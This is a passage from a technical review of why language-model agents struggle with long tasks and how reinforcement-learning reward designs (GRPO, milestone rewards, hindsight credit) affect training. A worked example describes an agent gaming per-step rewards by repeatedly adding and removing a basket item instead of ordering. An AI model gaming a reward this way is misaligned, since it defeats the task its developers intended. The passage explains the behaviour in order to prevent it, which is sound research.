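None of this measures how far ahead an agent plans. METR does exclude some trivially long tasks. For instance, it would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. But its typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent needs to remember what it has tried, but it may succeed by reacting to one problem at a time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In terms of the formula, much of the progress could come from a higher $p$ and better recovery.

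The choice of tasks also matters, because an agent has less need to foresee early mistakes when they do little harm. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work, including that they are scored automatically, have few limits on resources and are very rarely "punishing".

Naam compares METR's chart with figures for AI agents at work inside two companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's may come from the human timings, because METR's professionals are new to each task and an expert who knows the code can be much faster. Real requests are also less clearly defined than METR's tasks.

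METR updated its tests in November 2026, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This is evidence of weak research judgement, which may or may not involve weak planning.

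### Why do agents fail at long tasks?

Another approach is to read failed attempts and work out what went wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026) with 3,132 attempts by GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, of which 1,995 failed. The tasks involved using websites, running operating-system commands, querying databases and controlling a simulated pair of robot arms. They lengthened short tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest to 7% on the longest.

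A language model then read each failed attempt and assigned one of seven labels:

- environment, such as not noticing that a page had changed;
- instruction, such as overlooking an exception in the request;
- planning error;
- accumulation of earlier errors;
- memory limitation, when information no longer fits in the context;
- catastrophic forgetting, when the agent ignores something still in its context;
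- false assumption.

To check the labels, two experts independently labelled 40 failures. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's agreement with a human annotator was higher, at 0.84.

| Domain | Success rate | Failures labelled planning error | Other common labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 24.1% | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
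| Operating system | 40.3% | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Databases | 36.9% | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 42.2% | 94.9% | All others together 5.1% |

Weighting these shares by the number of failures puts planning errors at about 51% of the total and memory limitation at about 12%. The separate figures for each model imply 57% for planning, so the paper's results are not entirely consistent. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of the GPT model's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's.

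Wang and colleagues' results do not show that planning causes more than half of long-horizon failures, because their "planning error" label covers both bad plans and single wrong actions under a good plan, such as a command with a syntax error. Sinha and colleagues would call those wrong actions execution errors. The study has no separate label for execution, so we cannot tell from it what share of failures execution caused. The robot result also partly reflects the set-up. The agent wrote its complete list of movements in advance and the simulator carried them out, so little except the plan could go wrong.

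The share of failures attributed to an accumulation of earlier errors depends heavily on how researchers label them. Wang and colleagues found such accumulation in only 0.1% of operating-system failures and in none elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues reread failed attempts from three other agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. Some of these failures already had the label "inefficient plan".

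### Tests that would isolate planning

Researchers can separate the three abilities by supplying them one at a time. Suppose an agent completes 30% of a set of long tasks unaided, 45% when it receives a correct plan, and 80% when it also receives an accurate summary of the state before each turn. Poor planning would then explain only a modest part of its failures, and losing track of the state would explain most of the rest. Failures on the remaining 20% of tasks would be mainly execution errors.

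A more direct test is to give the agent an early choice that it cannot reverse. The Sokoban corridor levels do this, since the obvious first push blocks the corridor. A coding version might start with a choice between two database formats, only one of which can support a feature that the agent must add 30 turns later. Researchers could score only the first choice, so that later mistakes would not affect the result. They could then move the feature to turn 10 or turn 50 to see how far ahead the agent's choices remain better than chance. The tasks would have to be unfamiliar, because an agent that has often seen the better format in training could choose it out of habit.

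Changing the goal midway would test whether an agent can adapt. Lee points out that workplace goals often change during a project, whereas benchmark tasks usually stay fixed. If a user asks on turn 20 for the program to work offline, an agent following a routine might carry on as before, while one with a plan should revise the parts that rely on a connection and keep the others. But an agent that decides afresh on every turn could also adapt, without looking ahead. The test would be more informative if researchers warned the agent at the start that the request might come. An agent that plans should then avoid early choices that would make the change difficult, and researchers could check for this before the request arrives.

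## Why is training harder on longer tasks, and does practice on short ones carry over?

Long tasks are harder to learn from as well as harder to complete. An agent trained on an outcome reward has to succeed some of the time to learn, and small errors compound so quickly that an untrained agent may almost never finish a long task. Developers could avoid this by training on short tasks, but only if the agent can apply what it learns to longer ones.

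### When every attempt fails

An agent that gets each decision right 90% of the time and cannot repair a mistake would complete a 10-step task in about 35% of rollouts and a 50-step task in about 0.5%. GRPO provides no training signal when all the rollouts in a group score the same. The table shows how often a group of eight contains a success.

| Steps in the task | Rollouts that succeed | Groups with at least one success |
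|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 97% |
| 20 | 12% | 65% |
| 30 | 4% | 29% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% |

Groups with eight successes are extremely rare here, so the last column is also the share of groups that the agent can learn from. On the 50-step task, it learns nothing from about 24 groups in every 25. A developer could use larger groups, but would need about 660 rollouts in each to get back to the 10-step task's 97%. Each rollout is also five times as long, so each group would take over 400 times as many steps as a group of eight on the 10-step task.

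*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports that only about 0.2% of rollouts were usable for training with an outcome reward, compared with about 95% with the paper's own method.

The problem shrinks quickly as the agent improves. If it got each decision right 99% of the time, it would complete the 50-step task in about 61% of rollouts, and 98% of groups would contain both successes and failures. Training on short tasks could therefore prepare an agent for long ones by first improving its accuracy on each decision.

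*h1* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason over more steps, analyses this idea in a simplified mathematical model. If training starts on full-length tasks with an outcome reward, the number of rollouts needed for each update grows exponentially with the number of steps. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them requires exponentially fewer rollouts, and is equivalent to rewarding every correct step. The model assumes that practice on short tasks does not improve the agent's skill at later steps. It only makes the agent more likely to reach those steps without a mistake, so that it can start learning them. The argument therefore supports lengthening tasks gradually, but gives no reason to expect an agent trained only on short tasks to manage long ones.

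*AgentGym-RL* (Xi et al., 2026) uses a similar schedule. Its agents begin with few interactions per episode and get more as training continues. The paper reports that this makes training more stable.

### A long rollout says less about each decision

Even when some rollouts succeed, the reward gives less information about any one decision in a longer task. A wrong first decision guarantees failure in both examples, while a correct one leaves the agent with a 39% chance of success in the 10-step task and only 0.6% in the 50-step task. The random variation caused by later steps is therefore about 1.3 times as large as the effect of the first decision in the 10-step task and about 13 times as large in the 50-step task.

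Failed rollouts also give a misleading training signal. If the agent continues to the end after a mistake, an average failed rollout on the 50-step task contains about 45 correct decisions, which GRPO penalises as much as the wrong ones. The number of rollouts needed to average out this noise rises steeply with task length.

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) likewise argues that the variance of the return following a given action can grow exponentially with the horizon. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so its variance can only grow this way relative to the effect of the action. The paper describes two further problems with methods that have no value function. One is that a group average is a poor substitute for a value estimate late in a long task. By turn 30, one attempt to fix a bug may have a working test while another has broken the build, yet GRPO compares both with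 the same average.

The other problem is that as tool outputs accumulate, a model increasingly produces text to which it would normally assign a low probability, such as meaningless repetition. A policy gradient depends on the logarithm of each token's probability, so these unlikely tokens can cause very large updates. This could explain why training on long tasks sometimes collapses instead of just progressing slowly.

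### Changing only the length

Longer tasks are usually more complicated too, so a failure on one may have nothing to do with its length. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates length from complexity by using tasks that have the same decision rules and require the same kind of reasoning but need different numbers of actions. The paper reports that greater length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable, and attributes this to the difficulties of exploration and credit assignment.

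The study's tasks included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a third-party entry about the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and the number of empty cells in a 9-by-9 Sudoku grid set the length. The entry's term for the instability is "catastrophic collapse", so the agents apparently lost abilities they had already gained.

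Kim and colleagues then reduced the number of decisions by letting the agent use macro actions, which combine several actions into one, and by dividing the overall goal into subgoals. In Sudoku, a macro action might fill three cells in one turn, and a subgoal might be to complete one 3-by-3 block. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that these changes made training more stable and improved performance on all three kinds of task. According to labindex, training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again, which is further evidence that length was the cause.

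Macro actions help when each turn carries its own risk of error, such as a badly formatted command or a misread board, because they reduce the number of turns. The agent still has to fill every cell, so if its only mistakes were wrong digits, made equally often either way, filling three cells at a time would not change its chance of completing the puzzle. Suppose an agent gets 99% of cells right and handles 97% of turns without a turn-level error. With 30 empty cells, it would succeed about 30% of the time filling one cell per turn and about 55% of the time filling three, because it would need only ten turns.

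The disadvantage is that the agent receives no feedback until the macro action has finished. This matters little in Sudoku, where every move has a predictable result, but it could cause serious problems on a website that changes unexpectedly. If the number of actions is fixed, the agent can also continue past the point where it should stop. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents did better when they could choose how many actions to combine.

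*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) trained agents on Sudoku puzzles that required at least 5, 10 or 15 moves, with a reward only for solving the puzzle. On the longest puzzles, an agent using GRPO took more and more turns beyond the 15 it needed as training went on, while one using the paper's own method stayed close to the minimum. An outcome reward without discounting does not penalise extra turns, so the rollouts an agent learns from can become longer than its task requires.

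The best limit on the number of turns depends on the task, because extra turns help if the task needs them but otherwise add mostly noise. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) trained agents using GRPO with a fixed limit of 50 turns. This long limit helped on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to complete tasks across several apps. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, it lowered performance and made training unstable.

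Outcome rewards alone can still work on some long tasks. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on AppWorld without intermediate rewards completed 86.9% of the normal test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones, the top result on the public leaderboard in February 2026. The agent also got more turns at test time. The training method uses only attempts by the current version of the agent, limits how far the model drifts from a reference copy, and updates it only on tokens the agent wrote. Some of the instability in other studies may therefore come from how they updated the model, but the result does not show that these precautions would work for an agent that initially never succeeds.

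### Why more data did not solve the problem

If rare successes were the only difficulty, enough recorded examples should overcome it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* using offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed collection of past behaviour. They generated up to a billion transitions for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times as many as usual. One task required a robot arm to rearrange eight cubes, two required an arm to solve versions of the button puzzle Lights Out, and the fourth required a humanoid robot to walk through a giant maze.

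None of the four standard methods tested could solve all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Performance often stopped improving well below 100%, no matter how much data the researchers added. Making one method's network up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough. The methods did solve versions with fewer objects, using data collected in the same way, so the recordings probably contained the necessary skills.

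Park and colleagues argue that the difficulty comes partly from bootstrapping, in which temporal-difference learning updates each value estimate using the next one. Errors in later estimates pass back to earlier ones and can accumulate over a long task.

The experiment used a "combination lock", a row of states with two possible actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point for every step until it reaches the end. The data covered every state and action evenly, so the agent did not have to explore.

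The researchers compared ordinary one-step learning with a version that looks 64 steps ahead. An $n$-step method corrects an estimate towards

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}),$$

which uses $n$ actual rewards before relying on another estimate. The longest lock had 4,096 states. Information about the end therefore had to pass through about 4,096 estimates with one-step learning, but only 64 with the 64-step version. If each estimate added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the value at the start would be wrong by about 41 points in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

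As the lock got longer, one-step learning's performance fell faster than that of the 64-step version. The one-step estimates matched their immediate targets about as well, but they were much further from the true values, and their errors grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference.

A second difficulty is learning the policy. Even with perfect values, a network has to learn which movement suits each combination of current state and distant goal, and this relationship can be very complicated. A hierarchical policy splits this work between one part that chooses a subgoal the agent can reach soon and another that chooses the movements to reach it.

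Using $n$-step returns improved results on many of the robot tasks, but hierarchical policies were needed for any success with the eight cubes. Park and colleagues also developed SHARSA, which combines the two remedies. It proposes several subgoals based on the recorded behaviour, chooses the one with the highest estimated value and imitates the recorded movements that lead there. SHARSA and a variant were the only methods to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered every one. Methods that use $n$-step returns assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, which may not be true of other data.

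This is strong evidence that length causes difficulties beyond making success rare, because the data already contained the behaviour needed. The point about accumulating errors applies less directly to most language-model agents. GRPO has no value function and so no bootstrapped errors, although PPO can have them. OpenAI Five also relied on value estimates over very long games, but it could discover wrong estimates by playing new games, which an offline agent cannot do.

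### How skill at near goals could extend to far ones

Training on short tasks avoids many of these problems, so it matters a great deal whether the skill transfers to longer ones. Kim and colleagues found that it often did, with agents trained on fewer decisions per task doing better on longer versions they had not practised. The researchers call this horizon generalisation. WisPaper reports that a model trained on Sudoku grids with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve grids with 45 at a high success rate, but gives no figure.

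High accuracy on each step could explain this without any additional planning. An agent that fills each cell correctly 99% of the time will complete 74% of puzzles with 30 empty cells and 64% of those with 45. WisPaper also attributes the transfer to per-step accuracy, and notes that the agents struggled with puzzles that needed a technique not seen in training. They had learned to apply the same rules for longer, which does not require looking further ahead.

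Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) offer a more general theory in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider agents that receive a goal, such as a location, and have to reach it. A policy has planning invariance if it takes the same action towards a distant goal as it would towards a waypoint on the way there:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $g$ is the goal and $w$ is a waypoint on the best route from $s$ to $g$.

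Suppose a robot has learned to reach any place up to 10 steps away and now has to reach one 40 steps away. The best route passes through a waypoint 10 steps from the robot. If the robot's policy has planning invariance, its first move towards the goal will be the same as its first move towards the waypoint. That move is correct because the robot has already learned to reach places 10 steps away. The goal is then 39 steps away, and the same argument applies with a new waypoint. The robot can therefore reach the goal without having practised a 40-step journey.

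The argument depends on several assumptions. Distances have to obey the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g),$$

which means that going through a waypoint is never shorter than taking the best route to the goal. The two are equal when the waypoint lies on that route. This suits tasks in which the agent only has to reach a state as quickly as possible. The description of a state must also include everything that affects the rest of the journey. If it left out the robot's battery level, for example, the quickest way to the waypoint might use too much power and leave the robot unable to continue.

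Planning invariance is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Myers and colleagues prove that policies with this property can exist and can generalise from near goals to far ones, but ordinary training on near goals need not produce them. The robot receives only the distant goal, so its network must still infer which nearby waypoint leads there. Models in the star graph failed to learn this same step, choosing the branch that led to the goal.

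Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, found a similar limit when they tested language models on finding the shortest path through a map. The models did well on maps they had not seen before but consistently failed when the paths were longer than those in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend this limit, and extra computation at test time did not remove it. In this task, the first move can depend on comparing entire routes, so a longer path can make that move harder to choose and also adds more decisions after it.

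### From four steps to sixteen

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (October 2026), Nie, Lan and colleagues showed that transfer can fail even when no single decision gets harder. They had agents process tables by sorting rows, filtering them, selecting columns or changing values. Each task required a chain of 4, 8 or 16 operations. At every step, the agent saw all the tables produced so far and two possible instructions. It had to choose the correct next instruction and write the corresponding command. If it made an invalid choice, the system rejected the command and left the tables unchanged. The agent could try up to twice as many commands as the task needed.

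The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on examples of correct actions, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The table shows how many of 20 new tasks each version completed.

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-step tasks only | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Same length as the test | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The model that had mastered 4-step tasks solved only 25% of 8-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. The last row shows that a model of this size could learn the longer tasks, so limited capacity did not cause these failures.

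Accumulated mistakes do not explain the result either, because the model's individual decisions were worse in the longer tasks. Nie and colleagues restored the correct history before each decision and tested the model on that decision alone. After the fourth step, it chose correctly 69% of the time in 8-step tasks and 50% of the time in 16-step tasks. The model had only two instructions to choose from, so guessing would also achieve about 50%.

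The researchers then changed only the model's input. A "compact" view still included the names of all the tables, but only the contents of those needed for the next operation. Without more training, the same model completed all 20 of the 8-step tasks and 18 of the 16-step tasks.

The compact view also gave the model a hint, because the researchers used their knowledge of the correct operation to decide which tables to show. To test how much the hint mattered, they named the relevant tables in both views. Of 20 tasks with 16 steps, the model then completed 7 with the full view and 19 with the compact view, so the hint explains only part of the difference. Input length alone does not seem to explain the rest, because adding eight irrelevant tables to 8-step tasks made the input more than four times as long but reduced the number of completed tasks only from 8 to 7.

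In a further experiment, the researchers removed the difference in length by training three models on 16-step tasks with the compact view and testing them on new 16-step tasks. Each model completed all 50 with the compact view and none with the full view. The models had learned to respond correctly to the compact view but could not apply this to the full view.

The result for transfer from 4-step tasks comes from a single trained model, though the difference between the two views appeared again on 20 new tasks. Nie and colleagues also tested a 27-billion-parameter model in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. After training on tasks of up to 24 actions, the model completed 26 of 30 attempts at new short tasks but only 5 of 30 at tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The longer tasks were also of different kinds, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of length.

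### What changes as the task gets longer

These results are compatible if transfer depends on whether a longer task keeps presenting the agent with familiar situations. A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so once an agent has correctly filled 15 of 45 empty cells, it has a grid with 30 left, which is within the training range WisPaper reports. Only the first part of the puzzle is unfamiliar. In the table tasks, the first few steps resemble the training tasks, but the display then fills with more tables than the model has ever seen together. The compact view keeps later steps looking like earlier ones, and the model recovers most of its ability.

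| Study | How the longer tasks differ | Transfer to longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Sudoku | More empty cells in the same grid | Often successful |
| Nie and colleagues, full view | More steps and more tables on display | 5 of 20 at 8 steps, 0 of 20 at 16 |
| Nie and colleagues, compact view | More steps and table names, but few tables shown | 20 of 20 at 8 steps, 18 of 20 at 16 |
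| Tong and colleagues, shortest paths | Longer routes to find | Consistent failure |

The shortest-path results suggest that familiar situations are not enough if the decision itself requires a longer search. The agent also needs to be very accurate or able to recover from its mistakes. A robot that takes a wrong turn can usually head for its goal from wherever it ends up, but one mistake in the combination lock erases all the agent's progress.

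The training method might also matter. Nie and colleagues trained their model by supervised fine-tuning on correct histories only, while agents trained by reinforcement learning, like those in Kim and colleagues' study, also encounter the results of their own mistakes. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Nie and colleagues' model chose badly even when they restored a correct history. Training the same model on the 4-step tasks by reinforcement learning, then testing it with both views, would show how much the training method contributes.

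A coding agent's long session resembles the table tasks more than Sudoku, because file contents and command outputs accumulate with every turn. Practice on bugs that take ten turns to fix may therefore transfer poorly to bugs that take fifty, unless the software around the model keeps its context similar to what it saw in training, for example by summarising earlier work. The agent could then come to depend on the summaries, as the models trained with the compact view depended on having most of the tables hidden.

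## How do rewards along the way compare with a single reward at the end?

An agent that receives a single score at the end of a long task has to learn about every decision it made from that score. Developers can give the agent more to learn from by adding rewards during the episode, or by dividing credit for the final score more carefully among its decisions. If its success rate then rises, the agent may have become better at planning, or it may only have learned the same behaviour faster and more steadily.

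The designs are easiest to compare on one task. Suppose an agent has to reorder the blue kettle from a customer's March order at an online shop and have it delivered to her office. This takes ten turns:

1. open the account page;
2. open the list of past orders;
3. open the March order;
4. open the kettle's page;
5. put the kettle in the basket;
6. open the basket;
7. go to the checkout;
8. select the office address;
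9. select standard delivery;
10. place the order.

The agent makes four attempts. In two, it opens the May order, which contains a red kettle, on turn 3 and carries out every other turn correctly. The red kettle goes to the office, and both attempts fail. The other two attempts succeed.

### The same score for every turn

With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, GRPO gives every turn in a successful attempt an advantage of +1 and every turn in a failed attempt an advantage of −1. Turns 1 and 2 were the same in all four attempts, so their updates cancel. On turn 3, the agent becomes more likely to open the March order and less likely to open the May order. The outcome reward is enough to locate the decisive mistake here because the agent tried both options from the same page.

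The difficulty is in the later turns. In a failed attempt, selecting the office address on turn 8 receives −1, even though it was the right address and no other would have saved the order. As the previous section described, GRPO's group average is misleading this late in a task, because the average is 50% but the chance of success from that page is close to zero. *From Outcomes to Actions* measured the gap between the group average and the actual chance of success in an agent that answers questions using a search engine, by grouping attempts that had reached identical search results. The gap could become much larger as the agent got more turns.

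### How an agent can collect step rewards in a loop

Rewarding progress, an obvious remedy, can give an agent more points for repeating one step than for finishing the task. Suppose the developer gives 0.2 points each time the agent puts the blue kettle in the basket and 1 point for finishing the task. An agent that adds the kettle once and finishes in ten turns earns 1.2 points. But if an episode can last 30 turns and the shop lets the agent remove the kettle and add it again, the agent can earn 2.6 points without ordering anything by adding the kettle on every odd turn from 5 to 29.

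Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to prevent such loops in 1999, called potential-based reward shaping. The developer gives each state a potential, Φ, which reflects how close that state is to the goal, and rewards the agent for changes in the potential. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the new reward as

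$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the original reward. Let Φ be 0.2 when the kettle is in the basket and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, adding the kettle earns 0.2 points and removing it costs 0.2, so the loop earns nothing. With γ at 0.9, adding it earns 0.18 points and removing it costs 0.2 one turn later, which discounting also reduces to 0.18.

The same cancellation happens on any route. When we add up the shaping terms over an episode of $T$ steps, every potential between the first and the last drops out:

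$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the developer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the episode's return. The agent cannot affect the state it starts in, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. Shaping can help training find that policy sooner because it rewards useful actions immediately. Training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so faster learning can also mean a higher final score.

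### Milestones on the way to the order

Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a looser version of this idea to web agents in a method called MiRA. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each task into subgoals and checks which of them an attempt has reached. The kettle task might have four: opening the order list, opening the March order, putting the kettle in the basket and placing the order. Progress then stands at 0.25 after turn 2, 0.5 after turn 3, 0.75 after turn 5 and 1 after turn 10, and MiRA fills in the turns between with a straight line. A network called the potential critic, $P$, learns to predict these values from the agent's past actions and current page. The agent's reward becomes

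$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)],$$

where α sets the weight of the milestones.

If α is 1 and the predictions are perfect, opening the March order earns 0.25 points on turn 3. Turns 1, 2, 4 and 5 earn 0.125 each, and each turn from 6 to 10 earns 0.05, in addition to the final reward. Opening the May order earns nothing if the critic detects that it is the wrong order. It might not, because Wang and colleagues derive the shaping signal from attempts that reached the goal, and few of those would have opened the May order.

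MiRA also trains a separate value function on final results alone. That function can detect the mistake too, since its estimate should fall from 0.5 to 0 when the agent opens the May order.

The guarantee about the best policy does not strictly apply to MiRA, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The potential critic keeps changing during training, and its value does not return to zero at the end. With α at 1, an attempt that fails at 75% progress therefore keeps 0.75 points. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise gets 75% of the way. The first earns an average of 1 point and the second about 1.31, so the second policy earns more reward even though it succeeds less often.

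The researchers tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a code-hosting service. All the results below are for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None on these tasks | 6.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then DigiRL | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then MiRA | 43.0% |

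MiRA's success rate is 7.9 percentage points higher than that of WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method. This is a fairer comparison than the rise from 6.4% to 43.0% that the paper's abstract emphasises, because supervised fine-tuning produced two-thirds of that rise. When the researchers removed only the potential critic, success levelled off at about 35%, so the milestones seem to account for most of MiRA's gain over WebRL.

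Some evidence suggests that the milestones did more than speed up learning. The agent trained without them had stopped improving, and it was still about 7.5 points behind when each agent had eight attempts per task, so MiRA improved more than the agent's consistency on tasks it could already solve within a few tries. The MiRA agent also got stuck repeating the same actions in fewer attempts, about 21%, compared with 25% for WebRL and 33% after fine-tuning alone. However, the share of attempts that ended with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to finish even when unsure, because training rewards successful endings so highly.

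An agent might get stuck less often because it predicts where its clicks will lead, or because it has learned a routine for each kind of site. Wang and colleagues describe MiRA as "compiling" planning into intuition for common web tasks, which sounds more like a learned routine. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of subgoals during the task, without further training, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, so keeping track of progress was evidently part of the difficulty.

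Milestone rewards also require someone to guess the right route. According to the checker, only about 60% of successful attempts completed every subgoal. For instance, a customer's agent could find the blue kettle by searching for its name, and a reward for opening the order list would discourage this shortcut.

### Working backwards from the result

Hindsight credit assignment needs no milestones. It waits until the result is known and then asks which actions contributed to it. HCAPO, which Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, has the agent's own model do this. The model rereads each decision with the successful final state added to its prompt, and the algorithm records how probable the chosen action now seems. The advantage of turn $t$ in attempt $i$ is

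$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \omega\,\frac{Q_{i,t}-\mu_Q}{\sigma_Q}, \qquad Q_{i,t}=\rho_{i,t}\,\gamma^{T-t}R_i.$$

The first term is the ordinary GRPO advantage. In the second, $R_i$ is the final reward, ω sets the weight of hindsight, and μ and σ are averages and standard deviations across the group. The ratio ρ is above 1 for actions that seem more likely in hindsight than the others in the same attempt, and HCAPO keeps it between 0.8 and 1.2.

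In a failed attempt, $R_i$ is 0, so $Q$ is 0 on every turn whatever ρ is, and HCAPO cannot single out the click on the May order. In successful attempts, it can give extra credit for opening the March order.

Even there, the calculation may miss the decisive turn. In the original theory, ρ is an action's probability given the result, divided by its probability without that knowledge. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of opening the March order at turn 3, and a 95% chance when it knows how a successful attempt ended, which gives a ratio of 1.9. Opening the account page has a probability of 98% either way, so its ratio is 1. HCAPO instead divides by the average hindsight probability over the attempt. If the other nine turns all have a hindsight probability of 98%, turn 3 gets a ratio of about 0.97 and the routine turns get slightly more than 1.

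HPO, the method in *From Outcomes to Actions*, can separate the turns of a failed attempt. A small language model converts each step, meaning the situation and the action together, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar steps get embeddings that are close together. The algorithm then looks for a scoring function $v$ that is high for steps from successful attempts and low for the agent's steps in general:

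$$\max_v\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[v]\big), \quad |v(x)-v(y)|\le d(x,y).$$

The condition on the right prevents the scores of two steps from differing by more than the distance between their embeddings. After normalising the scores, HPO combines them with the GRPO advantage:

$$A_t=\frac{A_{\text{attempt}}+\omega A_{\text{step}}}{1+\omega}.$$

The researchers set ω to 0.5. In a failed attempt, a step score of +1 for opening the order list raises that step's advantage from −1 to about −0.33, while a step score of −1.5 for opening the May order lowers that step's advantage from −1 to about −1.17. The offline version of HPO takes its successful steps from eight stored successes per task, so it can still learn when every new attempt fails.

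The weakness is that similar steps can have very different consequences. "Open the order of 3 March" and "open the order of 3 May" differ by one word, and if their embeddings are close together, their scores must be close too. HPO would then detect a pointless search more easily than a step opening the wrong order.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The figures are success rates, except for SearchQA, where they are average accuracy on seven question sets.

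| Benchmark | Turn limit | GRPO | PPO | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text | 50 | 77.6% | 80.4% | 91.4% (HCAPO) |
| WebShop, online shopping | 15 | 66.1% | 68.7% | 73.8% (HCAPO) |
| SearchQA, questions with a search engine | 4 | 39.5% | 40.5% | 43.9% (offline HPO) |
| TextCraft, crafting items in a text game | 30 | 87% | 89% | 93% (offline HPO) |

HCAPO's gains over GRPO are large, although Tan and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same situation, made almost the same gains, scoring 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. HCAPO's advantage over GRPO may therefore come from assigning credit more finely, and hindsight is only one way to do that.

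Agents trained with HCAPO also took fewer steps on WebShop, about 5.8 on average compared with 7.8 for GRPO. This could reflect better planning, but it could also reflect the discount factor of 0.95 in HCAPO's second term, which gives early actions more credit when success comes sooner and would by itself favour shorter attempts. The paper's ablation varies the weight of the whole term, so it does not separate the effect of hindsight from that of discounting.

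The evidence suggests that HPO mainly makes learning steadier. GRPO's reward sometimes collapsed during training on SearchQA, and its final accuracy varied by 3.6 points between runs, compared with 0.3 for offline HPO. A larger ω made the agent improve faster early on but end slightly lower. SearchQA tasks allow only four turns. For both benchmarks, the researchers reported the saved version of the agent that did best on the test, which tends to inflate scores.

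### A reward after every turn

Some environments can score each turn directly. *GEM* (2025) presents environments for training language agents, including Sudoku and a number-guessing game that give rewards after each turn. The agent can then learn from the discounted return that follows each action, instead of one score for the whole attempt.

Suppose the shop gives 0.25 points for each of the four milestones, and γ is 0.9. The return from turn 3 is 0.57 if the agent opens the March order and 0 if it opens the May order. The first two turns of a failed attempt still have returns of 0.23 and 0.25 because the agent reached the order list.

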